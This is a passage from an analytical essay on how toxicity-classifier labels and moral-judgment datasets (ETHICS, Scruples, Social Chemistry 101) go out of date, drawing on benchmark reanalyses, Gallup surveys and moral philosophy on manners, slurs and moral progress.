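The English tweets about sexism and racism suggest why. The people who collected them had searched for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest, and most of the abusive tweets in the chronological test insulted its contestants. The annotators knew the programme and could tell that an insult to "Kat" was an insult to a woman, but the name hardly appeared in the earlier tweets used to train the classifier. Even a model with extra training on hate speech caught only 40 per cent of the abusive tweets in the chronological test, compared with 84 per cent in the random split. When the researchers deleted words tied to particular topics, the gap between the two splits shrank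 from 12.9 to 9.7 points. The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", so its subject matter changed little in eight years.

Jin and colleagues conclude that new topics caused most of the decline. This explanation doesn't require any change in what people consider sexist or in what insults mean. Later posts aren't always harder to classify. OpenAssistant, a chatbot model trained on neither split, scored seven points higher on the newest of these tweets than on the random selection, probably because more of the newest ones contained swear words.

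Classifiers can also do badly on posts older than their training data. *ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 did worse on the early years, while training on all years gave steadier results. Classifiers therefore seem to struggle with posts written long before or long after their training data.

### Twenty models and six years of Reddit

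In the most ambitious test, *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 models to label Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic". OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful comments fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its F1 on the other comments was 0.74 in both 2017 and 2022. Most of the other models got worse on hateful comments and better on harmless ones. The paper attributes this to outdated associations, such as "gammon" with ham.

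That is also the pattern that a falling share of hateful comments would produce. The paper doesn't give the yearly shares, but its results reveal them. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored 0 on hateful comments every year, evidently because it called everything respectful. If a share *q* of the comments is harmless, such a model has an F1 on harmless comments of

F1 = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 give *q* = 0.50 and 0.71, so about 50 per cent of the comments were hateful in 2017 and about 29 per cent in 2022.

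The last two columns below give estimates, calculated from the shares and the published F1 scores, of how many hateful comments each model caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Perspective is Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. The two models other than Perspective and GPT-4o are freely available language models.

| Model | F1 on hateful comments, 2017 and 2022 | F1 on others, 2017 and 2022 | Hateful comments caught, % | Others wrongly flagged, % |
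|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.74 | 80, 81 | 30, 36 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75, 0.56 | 0.76, 0.76 | 73, 66 | 22, 30 |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.63 | 48, 48 | 43, 44 |
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.84 | 35, 34 | 7, 8 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large as their example of long-term decline, but it was hardly better than guessing in both 2017 and 2022. Perspective didn't change much either.

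GPT-4o caught the same proportion of hateful comments in both years. If it had also wrongly flagged the same proportion of harmless ones, its F1 on hateful comments would still have dropped to about 0.64, so the changed mix of hateful and harmless comments explains roughly four-fifths of the fall. The rest comes from its false-alarm rate, which rose from 30 to 36 per cent. FLAN-T5-xl got somewhat worse at both catching hateful comments and avoiding false alarms. These changes could mean that the classifiers really did get worse as language changed, but judging by the published scores, the 2017 sample had only about 120 comments, 60 of them harmless. The margin of error on GPT-4o's 30 per cent is therefore about 12 points either way.

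### Where the Reddit comments came from

The comments are an odd test of English hate speech. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected them for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* to study languages spoken around Singapore, and deliberately filtered out English. Annotators marked 81 per cent of the 15,000 comments as Indonesian, so British uses of "gammon" are unlikely to have affected classifiers' results much. The team translated all the comments with Google Translate for one experiment, and *Hatevolution* apparently uses these translations as its "English version". A classifier trained and tested on the translations caught only half of the attacks, while one built for Indonesian social media caught 68 per cent of them in the original. If machine translation handles recent slang worse than old slang, a model could fail because of translation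 errors and appear to be out of date.

The labels in the yearly test also don't quite match Haber and colleagues' definition of hate speech, which is attacks on groups with protected characteristics such as race. Annotators looked for online attacks, meaning anger or malice directed at an identifiable target, so a comment like "he is a fool" would count as hateful. About 71 per cent of the attacks were aimed at individuals and only 9 per cent at social groups. All three annotators agreed on only 49 per cent of the comments.

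Across the full dataset, the share of attacks fell from 52 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2022, but this does not necessarily mean that Reddit became politer. The team found 9,000 of the comments by searching for insults, chose 5,000 with the help of a classifier and drew only 1,000 at random. If the mix of these methods varied from year to year, sampling alone could have changed the share.

### Sentences with new words

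In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or sense that had appeared between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "ice" for petrol and diesel cars. A reliable classifier should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their answer for more than 10 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its answer for 9 per cent and Perspective for 3 per cent.

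This design avoids the problem with F1 because it compares two versions of the same sentence, but it doesn't show that novelty caused the changes. If it had, GPT-3.5-turbo should have had the most trouble with words from 2022, because its training data ended in September 2021. It changed its answer for 12 per cent of the pairs with words from 2020, 22 per cent of those with words from 2021 and 12 per cent of those with words from 2022. An unusual but long-established synonym might change the models' answers just as often, but the experiment didn't test this.

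Only about 6 per cent of the sentences were hateful, judging by the scores of models that labelled every sentence harmless. When a model changed its answer, it had usually started or stopped wrongly flagging a harmless sentence, so these changes also have little to do with missed abuse.

### Do fixed benchmarks pick the wrong models?

*Hatevolution* also tests whether models that do well on a fixed benchmark do well on the yearly comments. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The paper reports negative correlations between the yearly test and all four fixed benchmarks, from −0.15 to −0.28. With only 20 models, every 90 per cent interval included zero, so the results don't show that a good benchmark score predicts a bad result on the yearly comments. No interval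 went above 0.24, which would count against a close match between the rankings if these figures are right.

However, the coefficients don't match the paper's score tables. The published scores give positive correlations, between 0.66 and 0.75, between the yearly test and each of the four benchmarks. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.39 between the model rankings on two of the fixed benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, but the published scores give 0.93. The same three models take the top places on both benchmarks, and the same five take the bottom places.

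Fixed benchmarks predicted performance on the yearly comments fairly well, with some exceptions. The model that ranked first on HateCheck came ninth in the yearly test, and GPT-4o, which ranked first in the yearly test, came eleventh on a benchmark of implicit hate. These exceptions don't show that the benchmarks had become outdated, because the yearly comments differ from them in language and definition as well as in date.

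GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, but no one seems to have repeated the yearly comparison with those models. *PersonaHate* (2026) instead tested classifiers on subjects that emerged after many older datasets. Its 540 posts covered six such subjects, including vaccines, masks, the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine. The set was balanced, so a changing share of hateful posts could not distort the scores. Several commercial moderation services missed much of the hate on some subjects, and extra training on artificially generated examples improved all three classifiers that received it. But none of these subjects was new by November 2026. Unless a service catches more hate on older subjects, its misses may also come from general weakness.

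### Labels from a single date

Haber and colleagues' 14 annotators labelled the whole collection in one project, which must have begun after August 2022. The same team applied the same rules to comments from 2017 and from 2022, so any difference between the years has to come from the comments. This helps in studying language shift, but the yearly test can't detect norm change because the annotators judged every comment by the standards of the same period.

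If most people tolerated an insult in 2017 but most objected to it by 2022, annotators working in 2022 would mark it as an attack in comments from any year, including 2017. A classifier that had learned the older standard would miss it in all of them. Its score would be lower for every year, but it would decline from year to year only if people began using the insult more often. Whether the score falls or stays level across comment years therefore doesn't show whether norms changed.

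Di Bonaventura and colleagues say their yearly test might reflect changing views of what is offensive, among other shifts, but labels from a single date can't show changes in those views. The same limit applies to the eight years of Chinese comments, which three doctoral students labelled for a 2022 paper.

Separating the two effects takes labels from at least two dates. Imagine that a classifier trained in 2017 gets these results, with the share of toxic posts held constant:

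| Posts | Labels | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 85 |
| 2017 | 2022 | 80 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 74 |

The first five points of the fall come from relabelling the same posts, and the other six come from the newer posts. The five points would still combine the effects of changing norms, new annotators, new instructions and words that had gained new meanings. Without the middle row, all 11 points would seem to come from changes in language over time.

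### Friendly uses of slurs

A classifier can get much worse for one group of people while its average score barely changes. Suppose a filter flags every post that contains a certain slur, and these posts make up 1 per cent of all posts on a platform. When developers train the filter, 90 in every 100 of these posts are hostile, so it makes 10 mistakes. Years later the group has reclaimed the word, and 60 in every 100 are friendly. The filter now makes six times as many mistakes on posts with the slur, but its accuracy across the whole platform falls by only half a percentage point.

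A filter can become less accurate even if norms don't change. Annotators may have recognised friendly uses of a slur as friendly in both periods, but the filter makes more mistakes because those uses are now more common. Most of the people who lose posts will belong to the group that the slur was meant to hurt. Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024), who worked on reducing these errors, write of "compounded discrimination".

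Classifiers can also mistake talk about abuse for abuse. In Haber and colleagues' data, one commenter recalled that in primary school they were called a Malay slur for effeminate men. The Indonesian classifier, which had the best overall score, labelled this comment an attack, while a multilingual one got it right. Jin and colleagues found that a Chinese classifier flagged a comment saying that domestic violence can happen to either sex. These errors arise because classifiers learn to treat certain words as warning signs, however the writer uses them.

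Large language models can in principle use more context, and a developer can tell them who is speaking. They may still apply a written rule against slurs too literally. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how they moderate reclaimed slurs. Researchers who run this kind of test should report errors on friendly and hostile uses separately, and repeat the test as usage changes.

### When the classifier changes

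A classifier run as an online service can change even when the posts don't, because the company can retrain it at any time. The same sentence may then get a different score even if the same readers would judge it as they did before. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, which showed that updates to Perspective made its toxicity scores unreliable for comparisons over time.

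Researchers have often used toxicity scores to compare language models. Suppose Perspective rated 10 per cent of one chatbot's replies as toxic in 2021, and 6 per cent of a newer chatbot's replies as toxic in 2023. The newer chatbot may be safer, or Perspective may have become more lenient, in which case the old replies might also come out at 6 per cent today. To find out, researchers have to score both sets of replies with the same version of Perspective, which is possible only if somebody kept the old replies.

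The updated scores may well be better, for example if the company has retrained the model on more recent labels, but they can't be plotted on the same graph as the old ones. *Hatevolution* is less exposed to this problem if it scored all six years of comments with one version of Perspective.

Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen.

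From January 2027, researchers won't be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts or check published results. They also won't be able to score a new chatbot's replies with it to compare them with the scores in earlier papers. Anyone who wants to connect those earlier scores to scores from a replacement needs to run the same texts through both services before then.

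## How quickly might labels about everyday right and wrong age?

Developers also test language models on labels about conduct, such as whether it is wrong to lie about having a job. Slang and filters matter less here because most items describe ordinary acts in ordinary words. If such a label goes out of date, the most likely cause is a change in norms.

### Three datasets from 2020

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples collected in spring 2020 from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Labels in the commonsense morality part mark whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. Labels in other parts mark, for instance, whether an excuse is reasonable or which of two events is more pleasant.

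Crowd workers wrote the short commonsense items. Five other workers labelled each item, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. The long items come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. The researchers required at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement for these. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. One long item, labelled "clearly in the wrong", describes a jobless engineering graduate who spends each working day in a library and lets friends and family believe it is an office.

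*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used the same forum but kept the disputes. Its 32,766 anecdotes date from November 2018 to April 2019. Each direct reply with a verdict counts as one vote. The verdict can be that the author was in the wrong, the other person was, everyone was, or nobody was, or that the voter needs more information. The label is the verdict with the most votes, and the dataset also keeps the tally. In one anecdote, someone shuts the door on an insurance salesperson before he can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesperson. Many other cases are much closer. Lourie and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew exactly what share of the community favoured each verdict would reach an F1 of only about 0.71.

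*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected rules instead of verdicts. Crowd workers read one-line situations taken from the same forum, from a Reddit forum for confessions, from the "Dear Abby" advice column and from a collection of short stories. They wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. They also estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, from almost no one to more than 90 per cent. Nearly all of the 137 workers had spent at least ten years in the United States, and most rules have only one set of answers. The researchers kept controversial rules and marked them as such.

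Only some of the Social Chemistry labels can go out of date. Workers had to record whether the judgment expressed in each rule was that an act is good or bad, rather than their own view, so that label stays correct even if everyone comes to disagree with the rule. Their estimates of how many people agree with the rule can go out of date, as can their answers about whether the act is legal where they live. New York, for instance, legalised recreational cannabis in 2021.

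### Why clear cases should last longer

A majority label becomes outdated when most of a comparable annotator pool would choose a different label. How soon that happens depends on how fast opinion changes and how far it is from an even split. According to Gallup (2026), the share of US adults who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, or about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is fast for a moral question.

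If opinion on a dataset's items moved towards the other side at the same speed, an act that 55 per cent of people call wrong would lose that majority in a little over three years. An act at 80 per cent would take 20 years, and one at 95 per cent would take 30. ETHICS should therefore age more slowly than Scruples, even if opinion on both datasets' items moves equally fast.

The filters in ETHICS are less reliable at removing contested acts than they appear, though. If an act divides the pool exactly in half, at least four of five workers will still match the writer's intended label about 19 per cent of the time. Workers had instructions to write clear-cut items, so few such acts should have reached this stage. On Reddit, voters can see which comments are already popular, so 95 per cent agreement may overstate how many people would reach the same verdict independently.

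Half of the anecdotes in Scruples have eight votes or fewer, so a second set of voters in the same week would have changed many of the closer verdicts by chance.

### Wrong from the start, or out of date?

Nobody appears to have relabelled any of the three datasets years later in a way that would measure ageing. The nearest thing for ETHICS is an audit, *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), for which Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random examples from each of three parts of the dataset. They disagreed with 19 per cent of the labels in the utilitarianism part, where the label records which of two events is more pleasant. They also found that 17 per cent of the utilitarianism examples needed more context, as did 8 per cent of those in the deontology part, which covers duties.

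People's idea of a pleasant event can't have changed enough in four years to explain the 19 per cent. Most of the labels in that 19 per cent were either mistaken when the workers gave them or open to reasonable disagreement. With only two auditors and 100 pairs, it is hard to say how many were plain mistakes. Treating the whole figure as ageing would wrongly imply that ETHICS had lost about 5 per cent of its correct labels each year since 2020.

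Scruples also contains errors unrelated to time. A program extracted the votes from the comments, and when Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 9 per cent of the votes it had counted against the author were misclassified.

Differences between annotator pools can look like ageing too. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel the short commonsense test items, and the majority label matched the original for 93.9 per cent of them. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. If a developer found the same 6.1 per cent mismatch with a new pool in 2026 and attributed it all to time, they would estimate an ageing rate of about 1 per cent a year.

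*NLPositionality* (2023) collected new judgments on whether actions in Social Chemistry 101 were socially acceptable, to study whose views datasets reflect. It used only items whose expected agreement was about 50 per cent. The original workers had estimated how many other people would agree, whereas the new ones gave their own opinion, so comparing the two sets of answers can't show drift.

The rate at which these datasets age is therefore unknown. Surveys that repeat moral questions can at least show which rates are plausible.

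### Fast and slow movers

Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether various behaviours are morally acceptable. The table combines Gallup's figures with those in FaithTalk 590's *Moral Acceptance of Birth Control, Gambling Drops Sharply in New Gallup Poll* (2026).

| Behaviour | Period | Morally acceptable, % | Average change per year, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 2001 to 2022 | 40 to 71 | +1.5 |
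| Gay or lesbian relations | 2022 to 2026 | 71 to 62 | −2.3 |
| Changing one's gender | 2021 to 2026 | 46 to 38 | −1.6 |
| Gambling | 2022 to 2025 | 71 to 63 | −2.7 |
| Gambling | 2025 to 2026 | 63 to 57 | −6 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 2023 to 2025 | 70 to 67 | −1.5 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 2025 to 2026 | 67 to 58 | −9 |
| Birth control | 2025 to 2026 | 90 to 83 | −7 |

Views of even a single behaviour can change at very different speeds over time. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that views of birth control and gambling were fairly steady for most of the period before acceptance reached record lows in 2026. Acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points that year. Because so many fell suddenly at once, the drops might partly reflect who answered the survey that May.

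None of the five falls in acceptance would have changed a majority label. Most people still accepted birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, and most had not accepted sex between teenagers or cloning animals even before the falls. The label for extramarital affairs is even further from changing. Only 8 per cent of Americans found them acceptable in the survey reported in Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*, so if acceptance rose 1.5 points a year, it would take 28 years to reach half.

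At least two of the 20 behaviours on Gallup's list have gained or lost majority acceptance among Americans since 2001. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose to a majority, while acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from 65 to 47 per cent. Two out of 20 in about 25 years is roughly 0.4 per cent of the list a year. This is a minimum for Gallup's list, because other behaviours may have changed too. The rate for ETHICS could be lower, because that dataset left out much of what Americans argue about.

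### Manners

Everyday manners have changed less. In the 20-year comparison in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, ratings on average rose most for crying (0.56 points on the six-point scale) and listening to music on headphones (0.48), and fell most for flirting (0.34) and arguing (0.31). The rating of a typical behaviour changed by about 0.2 points, ignoring direction.

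If ratings above the midpoint were labeled "acceptable", even crying would have changed labels only if its first rating was within about half a point of the midpoint. These figures are averages over ten situations, so the judgment of a single situation could have moved further. Because the study has only two dates, it can't detect a norm that changed and then changed back.

Some changes in opinion increase agreement with an old label. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, fighting and arguing lost the most approval between 1974 and 2023. Fighting now averages 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 9. Americans probably already disapproved of it in 1974, so a label of "wrong" from that year would have more support today.

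The study's explanation is that arguments about harm and unfairness persuade people more reliably than appeals to tradition or religion do. If so, acts that plainly hurt others should rarely become acceptable, but people may start to condemn harms they used to overlook.

### Reddit verdicts and the pandemic

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on more than seven million verdicts posted to the forum "Am I the Asshole" from 2013 to April 2020. The forum doesn't vote again on old posts, so these verdicts don't directly show whether judgments of the same post have changed. A post's official verdict is the one in the highest-scoring comment after 18 hours, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022).

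No one seems to have published a year-by-year trend in the verdicts, and one would be hard to interpret. If the share of posters judged at fault rose from 30 to 35 per cent, voters might have become stricter, or people might have begun to post about worse behaviour. The posters' backgrounds could matter too. *Controversy and Group Certainty* cites research from 2022 in which men and older people received harsher verdicts, although *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* disputes the finding about men. Researchers could get closer to measuring ageing by comparing verdicts on nearly identical dilemmas from different years.

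Everyday norms changed within weeks during the pandemic. Social Chemistry 101 gives shaking hands with an opponent after a defeat as an example of good behaviour. In spring 2020, while workers were writing items for ETHICS, health officials were telling people not to shake hands. Handshakes later returned, so a label from 2019 would have been outdated in 2020 and correct again by 2026. Comparing only 2019 with 2026 would miss both changes. This example rests on common experience, not a survey, so it can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of change.

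### Which items should age fastest?

The following order is an inference from this evidence. Nobody has tested it on the datasets.

| Kind of item | Example | Expected speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and betrayal | Kicking a dog | Slowest | Most people agree, so opinion has far to go |
| Manners | Running a blender at 5 a.m. | Slow | Ratings of everyday behaviour moved little in 20 years |
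| Family, sex and gender roles | Having a baby outside marriage | Faster, with reversals | Opinion can move by several points in a year |
| Technology and health habits | Banning an ex from a Spotify account, or shaking hands | Fastest, in bursts | New products and diseases change what an act involves |

The last row has the least evidence behind it, and people quickly form firm judgments about some new habits. For a second set of labels in Scruples, crowd workers compared two acts and chose the less ethical one. They chose "ghosting" someone, which means cutting off contact without explanation, in 197 of the 274 training pairs that mentioned it.

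Labels for items of the same kind can also age at different rates. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* distinguishes, among other types, concealing something from overreacting to someone's behaviour. People can agree for decades that someone lied, but whether someone overreacted depends on how strong a response people consider normal. Judgments of degree like this should therefore age faster.

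### What a yearly rate adds up to

If a constant share *r* of the labels that are still current becomes outdated each year, and none becomes correct again, the share outdated after *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of labels became outdated each year, about 11 per cent would be outdated after the six years from 2020 to 2026 (1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.114). The last column applies each rate to the 3,885 items in the standard commonsense test of ETHICS, where a model would lose marks for giving the current answer to an item with an outdated label.

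| Outdated each year, % | After six years, % | After ten years, % | ETHICS test items after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | about 115 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 18.3 | about 440 |
| 5 | 26.5 | 40.1 | about 1,030 |

The survey evidence makes the highest rate unlikely. At 1.5 points a year, opinion moves nine points in six years, so only items that began within nine points of an even split could change sides. If only half of those items moved towards an even split, more than half of the dataset would have had to start within that range for 26.5 per cent of it to be outdated after six years. This is implausible for ETHICS and seems high even for Scruples. A rate of 0.5 per cent a year would require only about 6 per cent of items to start within that range, and the filters in ETHICS may have kept the share below that. Sudden shifts like those of 2026 could push the rates higher.

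A single rate also hides differences between items. If four-fifths of a dataset's labels aged at 0.5 per cent a year and the rest at 5 per cent, 7.7 per cent would be outdated after six years, and more than two-thirds of those would be in the faster-ageing fifth.

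## When judgments of offence change, is that moral progress or a change of manners?

An outdated label no longer matches what most people would say, but it may have been right when people gave it. A man who kept his hat on at dinner in 1920 was being rude, though he might not be today. People don't conclude from this that the diners of 1920 were mistaken about hats, whereas they do think that most white Americans of that time were mistaken to accept racial segregation.

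If a change in toxicity labels is a change of manners, like the change in norms about hats, the old labels remain correct for old comments and the new labels apply to new ones. If it is moral progress, like the change in views on segregation, the old labels were wrong from the start.

### Would it be wrong without the rule?

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions such as a dress code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. Researchers tell participants about a child who pushes another off a swing, or one who wears pyjamas to school, and ask whether the act is wrong. They then ask whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. They classify the judgment as moral if the answer is always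 yes, and as conventional if the answer depends on the local rule. Most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by the age of four, and they usually explain that pushing hurts someone.

The test shows what kind of judgment a person is making, but not whether the judgment is correct. Someone who believes that interracial marriage would be wrong in every country, whatever the law, is making a moral judgment by this test, but that judgment is mistaken. So even if people began to treat a slur as immoral instead of impolite, the test alone couldn't show that their views had improved.

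Surveys of offensive language don't include these questions. A New Zealander who calls a word unacceptable in every broadcasting situation may think insulting people is wrong anywhere, or may just want broadcasters to follow the rules.

### Offence without harm

Turiel holds that moral judgments concern harm, justice and rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged this with interviews in Bhubaneswar, India, where Hindu residents judged it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the residents did see harm, because they believed fish would arouse the widow's desires and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit.

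Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, therefore wrote five stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless, and asked people directly whether anyone had been hurt. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The researchers interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia. The table shows the average percentage of stories to which adults gave each answer.

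| Adults | Someone harmed | Would bother me | Stop or punish | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, high status | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

Low-status adults in Recife condemned far more of the acts than they considered harmful. Even when they found a story both harmless and offensive, they said the act would be wrong in any country in 76 per cent of cases.

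The last row matters most for toxicity labels. High-status Philadelphians, who were university students, would have been bothered by 65 per cent of the acts but thought only 14 per cent wrong everywhere. An annotator who is merely bothered by a comment and one who thinks it immoral may both vote "toxic", so a change in the share of toxic votes could come from a change in either reaction.

Each group had only 30 adults, and because the groups differed in race, religion and recruitment as well as status, the study can't show which difference mattered. Haidt and colleagues also never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable, a central question in Turiel's test. Later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked about both authority and harm, and many acts that participants called harmless still counted as moral violations. But people sometimes see harm that researchers overlook.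 When Edward Royzman and colleagues asked about a dinner guest who spits in his own glass before drinking, 71 per cent said it affected the other guests badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unresolved and lists blasphemy among the offences that researchers have mostly not tested.

Slurs raise a different problem because they have obvious victims, but the harm depends partly on convention. Royzman and colleagues observe that torturing a puppy would hurt it even if everyone approved, whereas wearing pyjamas to work upsets people only because there is a norm against it. A slur falls between these cases, since its sound is harmless and it hurts because listeners know how people have used it. Whether it would be wrong "without the rule" depends on whether we imagine removing only the prohibition or the history of contempt as well.

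### Are manners only manners?

The philosopher Philippa Foot questioned whether morality has any authority that etiquette lacks. Immanuel Kant had distinguished advice that depends on a person's aims from commands that apply whatever the person wants. "You should take this train" no longer holds if the traveller decides not to go home, but "you should keep your promise" still holds for someone who would rather break it. Foot pointed out in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. For example, someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense.

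Kant's defenders answer that a person can reasonably ask why etiquette matters, whereas moral rules give everyone a reason to act. Foot thought nobody had shown this. She thought a man who sees no reason to be moral may be a villain without being irrational, and morality may feel inescapable partly because people teach it so strictly. She did not think morality trivial, since people devote themselves to liberty and justice but hardly to correct manners. *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (Women in Parenthesis, 2021) reports that she later rejected the comparison with etiquette. Her point about teaching is still a reason for caution with survey results, because children firmly taught never to say a word may grow up to rate it more harshly, whether or not their schools gave them a good reason.

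Other philosophers accept that manners are conventional but hold that they matter morally. Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, discusses David Hume's example of a Spanish host who leaves his house before his guest to signify that the guest is now master of it. Hosts elsewhere express the same regard by leaving last. Buss argues that we owe people this acknowledgment of their dignity, so rudeness can be immoral even when it doesn't stop anyone from pursuing their goals. She adds that a code of manners that encourages contempt fails both morally and as a code of manners.

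Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, distinguishes etiquette, the local rules, from manners, the widely shared values behind them. Early Confucians treated both as central to virtue. Western philosophers mostly lost interest in them after the eighteenth century. In that century, critics attacked Lord Chesterfield's letters to his son for presenting politeness as a way to get ahead, and Rousseau called civility a deceitful veil. Publishers then began aiming etiquette books at women, and intellectuals came to regard the subject as trivial. Olberding thinks these are poor reasons for separating manners from morality.

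Eidelson (2023), in *The Etiquette of Equality*, extends the argument to language about social groups. Where dark clothes at a funeral express respect for the mourners, a guest who knows the custom shouldn't wear bright ones, even though nothing is inherently wrong with them. Similarly, a term can become disrespectful because people have adopted another to show respect. Ronni Gura Sadovsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Political etiquette* (2023). In her view, we owe members of vulnerable groups an assurance that others will respect their status, which gives us a strong moral reason to follow conventions that express it.

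If this is right, a change in manners can also change what people morally ought to say. Someone who used the polite word of 1960 in that year showed the respect they owed, but someone who knowingly uses it today, after its reputation has changed, may not. The old label and the new one can therefore each be correct for the time when it was given.

Some changes in polite behaviour don't fit this account. Eidelson recalls Martin Luther King's complaint that white people in the segregated South refused to call Black women "Mrs." The title already expressed respect, so when white people began to use it for Black women, they were extending that courtesy to people they had excluded. This is a much better candidate for moral progress than replacing one courtesy with another.

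### What makes a slur offensive?

Philosophers of language disagree about why slurs offend, and whether people can be wrong about how offensive a slur is depends on the answer. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, whatever they mean. This explains why even quoting a slur can cause offence, but not why people prohibited the word. The obvious reason seems to be that it expressed contempt for a group.

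Christopher Hom argues that racial slurs offend because of what they mean. On his account, a slur means roughly that members of a group deserve bad treatment because of supposed racial traits, and racist institutions help determine that meaning. His theory explains why slurs are worse than ordinary swear words. It less easily explains why a sentence such as "He is not a [slur]" still offends even though it denies the racist claim.

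Eidelson adopts Geoff Nunberg's theory that a slur means the same as the neutral name for the group. The two words differ as "ain't" and "isn't" do, which a dictionary would mark with a note about usage. A speaker who chooses the slur sides with the people who normally use it. In Nunberg's words, "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". Eidelson applies this to a lecturer who tells students that the Supreme Court recognised a right to "homosexual marriage". Earlier students would have heard a neutral description, but today's may suspect the lecturer of sharing the disdain of an earlier period.

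These theories give different explanations for a rise in a word's rating:

| Theory | Why the word offends | What a higher rating could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Lepore | It breaks a prohibition | More people know or accept the prohibition |
| Hom | It has derogatory content | The content has become worse, or more people recognise it |
| Nunberg | It links the speaker to those who use it | Its typical users have changed, or people think worse of them |

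All three theories fit the growing rejection of the n-word in New Zealand. Researchers could try to distinguish them by asking people to rate how offensive the word is in an insult, in a quotation and in a denial, and by asking who they think says it. An equal rise in ratings for quotations and insults would favour the prohibition theory. If ratings rose mainly among people whose idea of the typical speaker had changed, that would favour Nunberg's.

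On Hom's account, people who once gave a word a low rating may have missed part of what it already meant. On the other two accounts, the word may have become more offensive, so the earlier rating could have been accurate. None of the theories implies that contempt for a racial group was ever acceptable.

### Ways to recognise moral progress

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher measures progress by the problems people overcome, without assuming that they are approaching a final moral truth. Societies often fail to notice a problem because they ignore those who suffer from it. He therefore asks what people would agree on if everyone affected joined the discussion, used the best available information and tried to understand one another.

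In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasise inclusion, the recognition of people previously treated as morally unimportant. They also count better moral concepts and the abandonment of mistaken prohibitions as progress. A society may therefore improve by ceasing to condemn harmless behaviour, as well as by starting to condemn cruelty.

These accounts suggest asking whether people learned relevant facts, whether those affected had a say, and whether prejudice lost influence. These questions are about why opinion changed, which ratings don't record.

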